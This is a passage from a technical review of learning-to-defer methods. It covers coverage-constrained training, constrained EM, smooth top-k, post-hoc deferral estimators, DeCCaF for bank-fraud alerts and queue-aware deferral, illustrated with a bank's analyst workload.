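Here ε is the target coverage. Only cases the model decides alone count towards coverage, because combined answers also use an expert's time. The penalty is one-sided because the researchers assume that experts are usually more accurate than the model, so the router will defer as much as it can.

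The weight after step k is λ(β + k), where β is the weight before that step. Because the weight grows, training first reduces the classification loss and later focuses on meeting the limit. After 1,000 steps, the weight is about 53 if λ is 0.05 but about 500,000 if λ is 1. On CIFAR-100, setting λ to 1 gave clearly lower accuracy at low coverage than smaller values did.

Zhang and colleagues compared systems by their accuracy averaged over all levels of coverage. On chest X-rays, CL2DC scored 91.5% and the best alternative 90.1%. On MiceBone, it scored 85.3% and the best alternative 82.5%. The researchers gave the alternatives the same coverage constraint, so these results do not show that the penalty works better than other ways of limiting review. Part of the lead came from having both deferral and combined answers, since the MiceBone score fell to 84.1% without combined answers and to 84.5%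 without deferral.

They also trained one version of their system for coverage of 0.2 and another for 0.6, then moved each version's cut-off to span the full range of coverage. The two accuracy curves were quite different, so a system trained for one staffing level may not do well at another.

### Treating the right decider as unknown

Nguyen and colleagues' main method treats the choice of who should decide each training case as a hidden variable, z, and doesn't use coverage penalties. With ten analysts and a predictor, z has 11 possible values. The method uses expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating z and training the models.

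In the E-step, the method multiplies the router's current probability for each decider by the chance that this decider gives the true answer, then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the router gives an analyst and the predictor a probability of 0.5 each, and the predictor gives the true answer a probability of 0.6. The analyst's recorded answer is right, but the method smooths recorded answers to avoid zeros, so it might count this one as 0.9. The analyst's new probability is then 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6.

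In the M-step, gradient descent trains the router to predict these probabilities from x alone and trains the predictor on the true answers. If some analysts' answers are missing, the E-step estimates them with a separate model of each analyst, which the M-step also trains.

The method applies the limit on review between the E-step and the M-step. It replaces the E-step's probabilities with the closest set, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, whose averages lie within chosen bounds. With one reviewer and a cap, this multiplies the odds of review by the same factor for every case.

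Suppose four cases have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 of going to a person. Their average is 0.65, and the cap is 0.5. Multiplying the odds of each case by 4/9 lowers the average to 0.5.

| Probability before | Odds before | Odds × 4/9 | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 9.00 | 4.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | 4.00 | 1.78 | 0.64 |
| 0.60 | 1.50 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
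| Average 0.65 | | | Average 0.50 |

The order of the cases stays the same, and the probabilities near the middle change most. The factor is exp(−λ), where λ is the multiplier for the cap, here 0.81. The method finds λ by starting at 0 and raising it while the average is above 0.5. With several reviewers, each has one multiplier for the upper bound and another for the lower bound.

The multiplier works like a penalty on deferral, measured in log-odds instead of errors. The method recalculates it for every batch, so it changes as the predictor learns and nobody has to guess its value. The gradient does not need to pass through this calculation, because the adjusted probabilities are fixed targets during the M-step.

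However, the predictor trains on all cases, including those that will go to people. The limit therefore affects how the router assigns cases but does not make the predictor specialise in the cases it keeps, so this method lacks the benefit that Okati and colleagues expect from joint training.

### What the experiments found

Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on three sets of medical images with real experts' answers. Chaoyang contains images of colon tissue, and MiceBone contains microscope images of collagen fibres in mouse bone. The third set contains chest X-rays, and the task was to detect airspace opacity. They deleted some of the experts' answers at random and compared their method with three simpler ways of handling missing answers. Scores are again accuracy averaged over coverage.

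| Images | Experts | Answers missing | Best alternative | Constrained method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaoyang | 2 | 30% | 87.5% | 90.5% |
| Chaoyang | 2 | 50% | 88.1% | 90.0% |
| Chaoyang | 2 | 70% | 87.1% | 88.4% |
| Chaoyang | 3 | 50% | 90.3% | 91.1% |
| MiceBone | 8 | 30% | 81.9% | 83.5% |
| MiceBone | 8 | 50% | 82.2% | 83.7% |
| MiceBone | 8 | 70% | 82.6% | 83.1% |
| Chest X-rays | 1 | 20% | 92.3% | 93.4% |

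The method scored highest in every test, but the table mainly measures how well it fills in missing answers. When no answers were missing, all four methods were the same algorithm. On MiceBone, that algorithm scored 79.6% with complete data, less than the new method scored with 70% of the answers missing. The researchers attribute this mainly to experts whose accuracy differed between the training and test images.

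The workloads on Chaoyang are better evidence about the limit. The next table shows who decided the test images, with each pathologist's accuracy in the heading. In the balanced runs, the researchers set equal target shares for the pathologists. The last row comes from their conference slides, *Probablistic learning to defer*.

| Target for the predictor | Workload among pathologists | 91% accurate | 87% accurate | 99% accurate | Predictor | System accuracy |
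|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Free | 31.3% | 14.9% | Not used | 53.8% | 90.1% |
| 50% | Balanced | 24.9% | 20.4% | Not used | 54.7% | 89.7% |
| 25% | Free | 16.5% | 12.1% | 46.3% | 25.1% | 97.4% |
| 25% | Balanced | 26.5% | 23.1% | 26.4% | 24.1% | 96.4% |
| No limit | Free | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 99.4% |

Without a limit, every image went to the most accurate pathologist. Sharing the work equally lowered accuracy by about one percentage point or less, but on MiceBone it raised accuracy, because the expert who did best on the training images was not the best on the test images.

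The shares were close to their targets but not exact. With a target of 50%, the pathologists received about 45% or 46% of the images. Chance alone would rarely cause a gap that large on a test set of 2,139 images. With a target of 25%, one pathologist received 26.5%, or about 6% more work than planned.

The method was less accurate with small batches because it applies the bounds to each batch separately. On Chaoyang with two experts and 30% of answers missing, the score was 87.6% with batches of 20 and 90.5% with batches of 100. One batch of 20 may contain five images that need an expert and another may contain none, but the method pushes both towards sending the same share to experts. Modelling every expert also slows training. With eight experts, training took 12.8 hours on a GPU, compared with 4.4 hours for the simplest alternative.

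### Smooth versions of "pick the top k"

A network can also learn through the selection step if a smooth formula replaces the sorting. Xie, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Differentiable Top-k Operator with Optimal Transport*, describe selection as a transport problem, where fixed amounts must move from sources to destinations at the lowest cost. For the bank, the n alerts are the sources, and the destinations are the reviewers, who have room for k alerts, and the predictor, which takes the other n − k.

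The cheapest plan sends the top k alerts to reviewers and so has no useful gradient. Xie and colleagues add an entropy term, which favours plans that split each alert between the destinations. If the cost of a review is minus its gain, the probability of sending alert i to a reviewer is then

p_i = 1 / (1 + exp(−(G_i − τ)/ε)),

where G_i is the gain on alert i and τ takes the value that makes the probabilities add up to k. The number ε controls the smoothing, and as it shrinks the result approaches the ordinary top k. For the six alerts with k = 2 and ε = 0.05, τ is about 0.17. The probabilities are 0.93 for A, 0.83 for B, 0.14 for D, 0.08 for C, 0.03 for F and almost zero for E.

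The gradient has to account for competition between the alerts, because changing one gain also changes τ. If the gain on D rises by 0.01, D's probability rises by about 0.017. The other five probabilities fall by the same total, with the largest drop for B, the alert nearest the threshold. Xie and colleagues calculate these effects by requiring the totals to stay correct as the scores change. The calculation takes time proportional to the number of alerts, so it is fast even for large batches.

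This formula fills every slot, even when some gains are negative, unless τ must be at least zero, as in the threshold rule.

The approach extends to a team by making each analyst a separate destination with room for 20 alerts. The Sinkhorn algorithm solves the smoothed problem by repeatedly rescaling the plan, first so that each alert's probabilities add up to one and then so that each analyst's total matches its target. The constrained method of Nguyen and colleagues does much the same by multiplying everyone's odds by a common factor. The textbook *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) describes a similar method for transport problems with extra caps.

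The probabilities still have to be rounded to whole assignments, which can make the allocation worse. *Exact Optimal Transport by Matching* (2026) tested this by assigning each robot to one task. Robots travelled 6% to 37% further with a rounded smooth plan than with an exact method. Some smooth methods do not enforce the limit even before rounding. According to *Fast LapSum* (2026), one fast method places the threshold halfway between the scores on either side of the cut, so its probabilities need not add up to k. *Shiva-DiT* (2026), which selects parts of an image for a generative model to process, makes an exact top-k choice and uses a smooth approximation only for the gradient.

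No published work appears to test smooth selection for dividing decisions between a model and human reviewers. Xie and colleagues applied it to finding similar images, generating translations and limiting what a translation network attends to. *DOT-MoE* (2026) uses transport with fixed capacities to divide a network's neurons into equal groups, and *Selective Sinkhorn Routing for Improved Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2025) uses transport to route inputs among such groups. Both papers use "experts" to mean these parts of a neural network, not people.

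The closest work with scarce human staff concerns a maternal health programme whose health workers could call only 18 of 638 women each week. *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) trained predictions to improve the choice of whom to call. These predictions were less accurate than those trained separately, but they led to better choices, especially when data were limited. *A new perspective on classification* (2022) trained a model to rank card transactions for expected profit when fraud investigators can check only a limited and uncertain number of them. Both studies decide only where people's effort should go, whereas the bank also needs a predictor for the alerts that nobody reads.

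### From an average share to a day's alerts

If future alerts resemble the training data, limiting the reviewers' share during training should keep their long-run share roughly on target. It also trains the router for roughly the right staffing level, and does the same for the predictor if the predictor specialises. But Ramirez and colleagues warn that a model can satisfy a constraint on its training data and violate it on new data.

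One reason is that most of these methods limit the average probability of review, while the bank needs to control the number of alerts sent to analysts. CL2DC picks the option with the highest probability. Suppose a router that chooses only between a reviewer and a predictor does the same. If it gives every alert a 0.1 probability of review, the average is exactly on target, but no alert goes to an analyst. If it gives 380 alerts a probability of 0.52 and the rest zero, the average is just under 0.1, but all 380 go to analysts.

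Zhang and colleagues show the router's output for five galaxy images. The router assigns the model an average probability of 0.29 of deciding alone, but the model decides only one of the five images alone.

Drawing each decision at random would make the expected number of reviews meet the target, but the actual number would vary. If each of 2,000 alerts had a 0.1 chance of review, the analysts would receive more than 200 on almost half of all days, though rarely more than 230. *Unbiased Gradient Estimation with Balanced Assignments for Mixtures of Experts* (2021) notes that even balancing the probabilities across a whole batch does not remove this variation.

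Changes in the workload or the roster can cause much larger errors. If 3,000 alerts arrive, a router that sends exactly a tenth of them gives the analysts 300 instead of the usual 200. If two analysts are away, even the usual 200 exceed the others' capacity by 40. A deferral penalty fixed during training cannot respond to either change, although Saketos and colleagues note that the true cost of a deferral varies with the state of the system.

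## Training first and allocating afterwards

With separate training, the bank applies the limit on review each morning, once it knows who is at work, so it doesn't have to decide its staffing before training. Raghu and colleagues took roughly this approach with their eye photographs.

### The case for separate training

A change in staffing only moves the cut-off. If one analyst is ill, the bank keeps the same models and sends the other analysts the top 180 alerts instead of the top 200. The predictor can decide those 20 extra alerts because it was trained on every kind of alert.

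Separate training also needs fewer human decisions. The predictor learns from true answers alone, so the bank needs records of analysts' decisions only to estimate how accurate the analysts are. Joint methods generally need a reviewer's answer on every training case, and methods for several reviewers usually assume an answer from each one. If all ten analysts had to read the same 6,000 alerts, they would do 60,000 readings, which would take the whole team 300 days. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) says that most theoretical work assumes no limit on the number of such labels, and looks for ways to train with fewer.

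In exchange, the bank gives up any accuracy the predictor could gain by specialising.

### How a charge for deferral weakens joint training

Joint training has another problem, which Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022) identified in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. If the extra-class loss includes a penalty c for each deferral, the predictor can underfit, meaning that it fails to learn even its training data.

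In the form they analyse, the loss becomes

−log q_y − c · [ sum of log q_k over all K answers ] − [h = y] · log q_defer.

The middle term is new. It rewards the network for giving some share to every answer, including the wrong ones, an effect known as label smoothing. On cases that the reviewer always gets wrong, the best share for answer y is

(η_y + c) / (1 + K · c).

Suppose c is 0.12 and the true answer is certain. With two possible answers, the right answer should get a share of 0.90 and the wrong answer 0.10. With 100 possible answers, the right answer should get only 0.086 and each of the others 0.009. The right answer still has the largest share, so the loss remains consistent, but a network trained on limited data can easily put such small shares in the wrong order.

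Narasimhan and colleagues confirmed this on CIFAR-100, where a small network could defer to a larger one. The small network's accuracy on its own training data fell as the charge rose. One-versus-all had the same problem when they extended it to include a charge. The problem was milder on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and should be milder still for a bank choosing between "honest" and "fraud".

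Mozannar and Sontag's original weights avoid the smoothing only on cases the reviewer gets right. Liu and colleagues describe a later loss that removes the smoothing for a single expert and still allows joint training. The underfitting therefore comes from particular losses rather than from joint training in general.

### Adding the charge after training

Narasimhan and colleagues proposed two remedies, which they call post-hoc estimators. Both train the predictor with no charge and bring the charge in later.

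The first method, threshold correction, uses estimates of the predictor's and the reviewer's chances of error. It applies the threshold rule to the estimated gain, deferring a case when the predictor's estimated chance of error exceeds the reviewer's by at least c. Changing c requires no further training, and a bank with a fixed number of review slots can ignore c and send reviewers the alerts with the largest estimated gains.

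One network produces both estimates. Its loss has an ordinary softmax term for the answers and a yes-or-no term for whether the reviewer is right. With one reviewer and λ = 1, the loss is the same as the separated loss that Montreuil and colleagues later studied for several reviewers.

The researchers also proved a bound on the extra loss that poor estimates can cause. Suppose the probabilities of "honest" and "fraud" are each wrong by 0.02 and the analysts' error rate by 0.03. With a charge of 0.12, the extra loss is at most 1.12 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.03 = 0.105 per alert, or 210 a day. This limit is higher than the 150 errors the predictor makes alone, so the bound is useful only when the estimates are very good.

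The second remedy freezes the predictor and trains a router with a score r, deferring when r is above zero. With φ(z) = log(1 + exp(−z)) as before, the loss on each training case is

[predictor wrong] · φ(r) + (c + [reviewer wrong]) · φ(−r).

A mistake by the predictor raises r, while the charge c and any mistake by the reviewer lower it. With perfect training, 1/(1 + exp(−r)) equals the predictor's error divided by the sum of the predictor's error, the reviewer's error and c. This is above one half exactly when the gain exceeds c.

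This router needs retraining when c changes, because its scores depend on a ratio. When trained with c = 0 on the six alerts from earlier, it scores B at 0.86, D at 0.83 and A at 0.80. If the bank then raises the cut-off to fill two review slots, it reviews B and D and removes 0.33 errors, whereas reviewing A and B would have removed 0.55.

In tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the expert was a network trained on only some of the classes, such as dogs. The two remedies were more accurate than the joint losses at most levels of deferral, especially when few cases went to the expert, where the joint losses did worse than an ordinary predictor used alone. A bank with few analysts can also defer only a few cases, but it has far fewer possible answers and its experts are people.

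These results support adding the penalty for deferral after training more than they support training the predictor and router fully separately. The supplementary material for *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* also describes a router trained on top of a predictor that had learned only from true answers. At most penalty levels, this router did worse than the paper's own versions, whose shared layers had also learned from the expert's successes and failures.

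### Comparing where the predictor and the expert do well

*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) proposes learning only a routing score when a predictor is too expensive to retrain.

One method gives every training case two weights, exp(−ℓ(m(x), y)/γ) for the predictor and exp(−ℓ(h, y)/γ) for the expert, where ℓ is the loss and γ controls how sharply a higher loss lowers the weight. This produces two versions of the data, one weighted towards cases the predictor handles well and the other towards those the expert does. The method then trains a classifier to tell the two versions apart. The classifier's score estimates the density ratio, which is how common a kind of case is in the predictor's version relative to the expert's. Cases with a low ratio go to the expert.

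If the loss counts errors and γ is 0.5, a right answer has a weight of 1 and a wrong answer has a weight of 0.14. On alert A, the average weight is 0.65 for the predictor and 0.91 for the reviewer, a ratio of 0.72. The ratio is 0.77 for B, about 0.93 for D and C (slightly lower for D), 1.01 for F and 1.10 for E. Ranking the alerts by this ratio gives the same order as ranking them by gain.

The match isn't guaranteed. As γ approaches zero, the ratio becomes the predictor's accuracy divided by the reviewer's, and C moves just ahead of D.

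To meet a limit, Soen and colleagues compute the score on validation data and choose the cut-off that defers the target share of cases. Changing the limit only requires changing the cut-off. However, their proof that the method finds the best rule applies to one charge at a time, and only when the loss counts errors.

The experiments used CIFAR-100 and medical images, with larger networks usually acting as the experts. All methods performed similarly on clean data. When the training data had wrong labels or rare classes, or the expert was a specialist, the new method was usually best or second best. A simpler method, which directly predicts the difference between the model's and the expert's correctness, beat it in two settings but failed badly in another.

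### Deferral without training a router

*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) avoids training a router. It uses conformal prediction, which turns a model's output into a set of plausible answers. The method uses cases with known answers to determine how large these sets must be to contain the true answer with a chosen probability, 1 − α.

If the set contains one answer, the model decides. If it contains several, the case goes to the expert who has been most accurate at telling those particular answers apart. For example, if the set is "cat or dog", only the experts' records on cats and dogs count. An expert can simply be removed, but adding one requires a small sample of that person's past answers.

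The table compares this method with the most accurate of four learned alternatives, using the same predictor design. The skin-lesion experts were simulated.

| Data and method | Accuracy | Share sent to experts | Human labels per expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, conformal | 99.2% | 49% | 1,500 |
| CIFAR-10H, learned | 99.6% | 100% | 50,000 |
| Skin lesions, conformal | 89.6% | 39% | 840 |
| Skin lesions, learned | 89.2% | 15% | 8,000 |

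The conformal method saves many labels. On CIFAR-10H, the learned method needed between 11,000 and 18,000 labels per expert before it reliably outperformed the conformal one, even when it started from an already trained predictor. But on skin lesions, the conformal method sent more than twice as many cases to experts as the learned method did. Bary and colleagues chose α to maximize accuracy, not to meet a limit on review, so the results do not show which method is better when experts can take only 10% of cases.

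The method also helps little when a bank has only two possible answers. Every uncertain set is then "honest or fraud", so the best expert for that set is the analyst with the best overall record. All 200 deferred alerts would go to that analyst unless the bank added individual quotas.

### DeCCaF

Alves and colleagues built individual quotas into a method called DeCCaF, short for "deferral under cost and capacity constraints framework". It has three parts.

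The first model is an ordinary classifier that estimates the probability that each alert is fraud. The second estimates the probability that a given analyst would judge an alert correctly. This one model covers the whole team and takes the alert and the analyst's identity as inputs, so it needs only one analyst's decision on each past alert. Pooling the team's data helps when each analyst has made few decisions, and the model can still learn how analysts differ.

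The third part is a solver that assigns a whole batch of alerts at once. For each alert i and option a, A_{i,a} is 1 if the solver chooses that option and 0 otherwise. The options are an automatic "honest", an automatic "fraud", or one of the analysts. The solver's task is to

maximise the sum of P(correct | x_i, a) · A_{i,a} over all alerts and options,

subject to two conditions. Every alert gets exactly one option, and every analyst gets exactly the number of alerts in that analyst's quota for the batch. The published formula has "arg min" where this one says "maximise", but the text around it describes maximising the chance of correct decisions.

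The bank's 2,000 daily alerts, with 12 options for each, give 24,000 yes-or-no variables. If an analyst is ill, the bank sets that analyst's quota to zero and runs the solver again. The researchers used a general-purpose solver and found no significant improvement after 60 seconds. With only these two conditions, the task is a transportation problem, which linear programming can solve exactly.

The quotas are exact, so analysts receive their full number of alerts even when the classifier would do better. Alves and colleagues note that the quotas can be made maximums instead, which would suit the bank.

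To allow for unequal costs, they weight each training case by the cost of getting it wrong, again 0.057 for an honest application and 1 for a fraudulent one. This gives the right choice of decider for any single alert. With quotas, however, the objective should also include each alert's average weight, which the printed version omits. Suppose one alert has a 50% chance of being fraud and another a 5% chance. Their average weights are 0.53 and 0.10, so the same improvement in the weighted chance of a right decision saves about five times as much on the first alert, but the solver treats the two improvements as equal. Multiplying each alert's probabilities by its average weight would correct this.

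### Results on bank-account fraud

The researchers tested DeCCaF on a public dataset of one million synthetic bank-account applications, generated from anonymised real ones. Fraud made up 1.1% of the synthetic applications. A separate alert model flagged suspicious applications, and each flagged application went to either the classifier or one of nine simulated analysts. Each analyst's chance of error depended on the details of the application and on the alert model's score. In the training data, each flagged application had a decision from only one analyst, chosen at random, which gave about 2,900 decisions per analyst.

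The six scenarios combined two settings of the alert model, which flagged about 5% or 15% of honest applications, with three costs for a false alarm. Each scenario had 25 variations, made by pairing each of five random divisions of the training alerts among analysts with each of five sets of quotas.

The main comparison was a one-versus-all method that used the same classifier but trained a separate model for each analyst. It sent each alert to the decider with the highest score, or to the next best if that person's quota was full. The table gives the average cost per 100 alerts, counting a missed fraud as 1.

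| Honest applications flagged | Cost of a false alarm | Classifier alone | Random assignment | One-versus-all | DeCCaF | Variations where DeCCaF beat one-versus-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0114 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 13 of 25 |
| 5% | 0.057 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 | 19 of 25 |
| 5% | 0.285 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 | 24 of 25 |
| 15% | 0.0114 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 21 of 25 |
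| 15% | 0.057 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 | 25 of 25 |
| 15% | 0.285 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 | 24 of 25 |

Alves and colleagues report that misclassification cost fell by 8.4% on average, but they don't name the method they compare against. It is probably one-versus-all, since the average reduction against that method in the table is close to that, at 8.8%.

DeCCaF had the lowest average cost in every scenario, but in the first scenario its lead over one-versus-all and random assignment was too small to be conclusive. When false alarms had the lowest cost, neither DeCCaF's nor one-versus-all's model of the analysts could rank their chances of being right better than guessing. Any benefit in that case may have come from choosing which alerts to leave to the classifier.

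The researchers credit DeCCaF's advantage over one-versus-all to its shared model of the team, but the solver may also have contributed. When quotas are filled one alert at a time, the result depends on the order in which alerts arrive. In the earlier example with two reviewers, Reviewer 1 should take A and Reviewer 2 should take B, for 1.80 expected right answers. If B arrives first, the one-at-a-time method gives it to Reviewer 1, and the total falls to 1.60. The experiment changed both the model and the assignment method, so it cannot separate their effects.

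Nor does it test separate training against joint training, because both methods used the same separately trained classifier.

The quotas also differ from the bank's. In one of the five sets, the classifier and each analyst had to take exactly a tenth of the alerts, and in the other four their shares varied around a tenth. People therefore decided about 90% of the alerts, while the bank's analysts can read only 10%. The researchers chose these shares to test how well the methods modelled every analyst, and applied them across the whole test set rather than day by day. The results show that careful assignment can help within a simulated team, but they give little evidence about how to choose the few alerts most worth a person's time.

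### Assigning cases as they arrive

If each alert needs an answer within minutes, the bank can't wait for all 2,000 before picking the 200 with the largest gains. It can instead set a cut-off using past data. If a tenth of last month's alerts had an estimated gain above 0.12, the bank sends each new alert above 0.12 to an analyst as soon as it arrives. Jointly trained systems can do the same. Mozannar and colleagues use validation data to choose a cut-off for one version of their loss, though they choose it for accuracy.

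In *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, Charusaie and Samadi (2024) prove that, apart from errors in the estimated probabilities, the amount by which such a rule exceeds the limit shrinks as the number of past cases grows. It shrinks at roughly the same rate as in Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee. Charusaie and Samadi's rule can also defer at random, which solves the problem of tied alerts.

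They object to training the predictor first when the system must also be fair to different groups, because the combined system may be unfair even if the predictor and the analysts are each fair. They therefore choose the automatic answers and the deferrals together, but still estimate the probabilities first. The objection doesn't apply when the only constraint is a cap on review, because the cap doesn't change which answer is best on an alert that isn't deferred.

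The other solution is to work in batches, as DeCCaF does. The bank could collect alerts for an hour, assign the 20 best suited to human review to analysts, and start again. This keeps to the quota exactly, but the first alerts in each batch have to wait, and an hour with few difficult alerts still gets the same number of slots.

### When the mix of cases changes

A fixed cut-off keeps the reviewers' share on target only while new cases resemble the old ones. Suppose 200 of the bank's 2,000 daily alerts concern newly opened accounts, and 64% of these are above the cut-off, compared with 4% of the other 1,800. The analysts receive 128 + 72 = 200 alerts. If a fraud campaign doubles the new-account alerts to 400 while the total stays at 2,000, they receive 256 + 64 = 320.

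With batches, the analysts would still receive 200 alerts. The cut-off would rise, and the predictor would have to decide 120 that the bank would previously have sent to a person.

*Available Guardrails* (2026) measures a similar trade-off for a system that declines requests it cannot answer reliably. When requests outside its scope rose to 30% of the total, the system's answers under the old rule were right only 75.3% of the time. Correcting the rule for the new mix raised this to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. If people handled the rest, they would receive 54.5% of all requests.

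The relationship between the cases and their true answers can also change. In Alves and colleagues' experiment, the alert model caught 57.9% of frauds in the data used to set its cut-off, but 52.1% over months 4 to 8. Conformal prediction has the same weakness because its guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the ones used to set it up. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), the share of answer sets that contained the true answer fell by more than 15 percentage points on four of eight tasks as the data changed over time.

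The bank can detect some changes from the number of alerts above the cut-off, without waiting for true answers. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes a test that sets ten cut-offs on past data. For each cut-off, it checks whether the share of new cases the model would keep has fallen below the expected range. If the test detects a change at any cut-off, the bank can reset its own cut-off using recent alerts, which brings the analysts' workload back to 200.

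But resetting the cut-off does not correct the estimated gains. If fraudsters start imitating honest customers, the files may look the same while the predictor makes more mistakes. Only new true answers can reveal this, and they may do so slowly. In *Available Guardrails*, monitoring with 2,000 checks detected a 2.5% change of this kind only 11.3% of the time.

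## Treating review as a queue

A bank that sets its cut-off each morning ignores how the backlog changes during the day. Suppose its ten analysts together read 25 alerts an hour over an eight-hour shift. If 60 alerts pass the cut-off in the first hour, 35 are still waiting at the end of it. The next alert the router defers will wait about 84 minutes and delay every alert that joins the line behind it. If the analysts had been idle, one of them could have started reading the same alert immediately.

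*Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) argues against using a fixed penalty for each deferral. A fraud team works at a limited speed, so the main harm from sending it one more case is the delay this causes. The threshold for deferral should therefore rise and fall with the backlog.

### The cost of one more case in the line

Saketos and colleagues turn this idea into a rule. In their model, time runs in rounds and at most one case arrives in each. The system sees how confident the predictor is, then either accepts its answer or puts the case in a queue for experts. The cost of a round is

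c_hold × (cases waiting) + c_exp (if the system defers the case) + c_e (if it accepts a wrong answer).

The best rule defers a case when c_e times the predictor's chance of error exceeds the marginal cost of deferral. With b cases already waiting, this marginal cost is

M(b) = c_exp + (expected future cost if the case joins the queue) − (expected future cost if it does not).

In this model the experts are always right, so the left-hand side of the comparison is the gain from review. M(b) acts as the shadow price, but it changes whenever a case arrives or an expert completes a review.

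The last round is the easiest to calculate because no later cases will arrive. Suppose the loss is 1 for an error, 0.1 for a review, and 0.01 per case for each round of waiting. In each round, the experts complete one review with probability 1/2. Waiting then adds an average loss of 0.01 × b(b + 1) while the experts clear a queue of b cases.

Suppose nine cases are waiting. If the system defers the new case, the queue is equally likely to hold ten or nine cases after this round, and the expected cost of clearing it is (1.10 + 0.90)/2 = 1.00. If the system accepts the predictor's answer, the queue is equally likely to hold nine or eight, and the expected cost is (0.90 + 0.72)/2 = 0.81. The difference is 0.19, and adding the review cost gives M(9) = 0.29. With an empty queue, the same calculation gives M(0) = 0.11.

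A case with a 20% chance of error therefore goes to an expert if no cases are waiting, and stays with the predictor if nine are. Each waiting case adds two rounds of delay on average, which raises the marginal cost by 0.02. The marginal cost is 0.19 with four cases waiting and 0.21 with five, so the case goes to an expert only if four or fewer are waiting.

In earlier rounds, the marginal cost also includes the effect on cases that have not arrived yet. Saketos and colleagues prove that it is never lower than its value for an empty queue in the last round, so in this example a case with less than an 11% chance of error always stays with the predictor. They also prove that the marginal cost never falls as the queue grows. Each confidence level therefore has its own maximum queue length, beyond which the system stops deferring cases at that level.

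Shortening the queue leads to more errors. In a simulation with a penalty of 2 per error, raising the waiting penalty from 0.005 to 0.5 per round cut the average queue from 2.8 cases to 0.2 and the share of cases deferred from 50% to 23%. Accuracy fell from 91% to 81%.

Wang and Rachev add drift as a second reason to move the threshold. During periods of drift, their predictor makes more errors on the same kinds of case. They prove that the best threshold on the predictor's risk score rises with the backlog and falls during drift. The lower threshold temporarily sends more cases to the queue, which gives engineers time to repair the model.

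This stops working when the required reviews exceed the analysts' capacity. If drift means that people must read 260 alerts a day to keep errors within a safety standard, but analysts can read only 200, the backlog grows by 60 a day. No threshold can then both meet the standard and stop the backlog growing. In the model, the router can also see directly whether the predictor is drifting, which a real bank would have to infer.

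### Learning from the cases that people review

The rule needs the predictor's accuracy at each confidence level, which nobody knows at first. Saketos and colleagues let the system learn this accuracy while running, but its labels are selective and delayed, because it sees the true answer only for cases it defers, and only when an expert reaches them.

Selective labels can leave a simple learner with a wrong estimate that it never corrects. Suppose the predictor is right 70% of the time at some confidence level, but its first five reviewed answers are all right, which happens 17% of the time. A greedy method that uses the observed share of right answers then estimates 100% accuracy and stops deferring those cases. It receives no more labels at that level, so the estimate stays at 100%.

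The opposite mistake corrects itself. If the system underrates the predictor, it defers more cases, and the new labels raise the estimate. The researchers' algorithm, KL-PBD, therefore assumes the lowest accuracy that is plausible given the labels so far. After n reviews, of which a share ĥ were right, it takes the smallest q for which

n × kl(ĥ, q) ≤ log T + log log T.

Here T is the number of rounds, and kl is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two yes-or-no outcomes with probabilities ĥ and q. If all n answers were right, q is exp(−(log T + log log T)/n). With T = 100,000, the assumed accuracy is 6% after five reviews, 50% after 20 and 87% after 100. At a marginal cost of 0.11, the system would need 120 right answers in a row before it relied on the predictor at that level.

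This pessimistic assumption does not overload the experts, because the algorithm still weighs the assumed error against the congestion that another case would add to the queue. When the queue is long, the algorithm delays learning as well as reviewing.

### What regret measures

Researchers judge such an algorithm by its regret, which is its expected total cost minus that of the best policy that knows the predictor's accuracy from the start and faces the same queue. Each wrong decision adds the difference in expected cost between the two options. In the last-round example, deferring the 20% case behind nine others adds 0.29 − 0.20 = 0.09.

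KL-PBD has two regret guarantees for K confidence levels and T rounds. If every level's accuracy differs from the thresholds by at least γ, regret grows no faster than K × log T/γ. For any accuracies, it grows no faster than √(KT), apart from logarithmic factors. Under the second guarantee, a hundred times as many rounds raises the bound on total regret about tenfold, so the bound on average regret per case falls to about a tenth. The researchers also prove that no algorithm can improve much on either rate.

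The constants in these guarantees are large. For the question-answering tests below, the second guarantee allows a regret of roughly 20,000 if all confidence levels are equally common. KL-PBD's highest regret on those tests was 452.

An algorithm can also have low regret while making many errors. In one simulation, the penalty was 3 for a review and 2 for an error, so neither the algorithm nor the best policy ever deferred. Regret was zero even though 32% of the answers were wrong.

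### Tests on question answering

Saketos and colleagues tested KL-PBD on school maths problems (GSM8K), competition maths (NuminaMath) and medical exam questions (MedMCQA). A small Qwen language model answered each question 20 times, and the share of answers that agreed determined the confidence level. The answer key served as the expert. The penalties were 1 for an error, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 for each round of waiting. One question arrived per round, and the expert had a 35% chance of completing a review in each round, so the expert could review at most about a third of the questions.

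The table shows total regret after 100,000 questions, averaged over 100 runs. KL-PBD+ is a less cautious version of the algorithm. The last three columns are for a greedy learner, a method that treats the share of agreeing answers as the true accuracy, and a cautious learner that ignores the queue.

| Model and questions | KL-PBD | KL-PBD+ | Greedy | Agreement taken as accuracy | Queue ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
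| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 100 | 35 | 426 | 256 | 224 |
| Qwen3-4B, NuminaMath | 424 | 108 | 1,057 | 232 | 7,647 |
| Qwen3-4B, MedMCQA | 100 | 40 | 2,237 | 2,579 | 7,611 |
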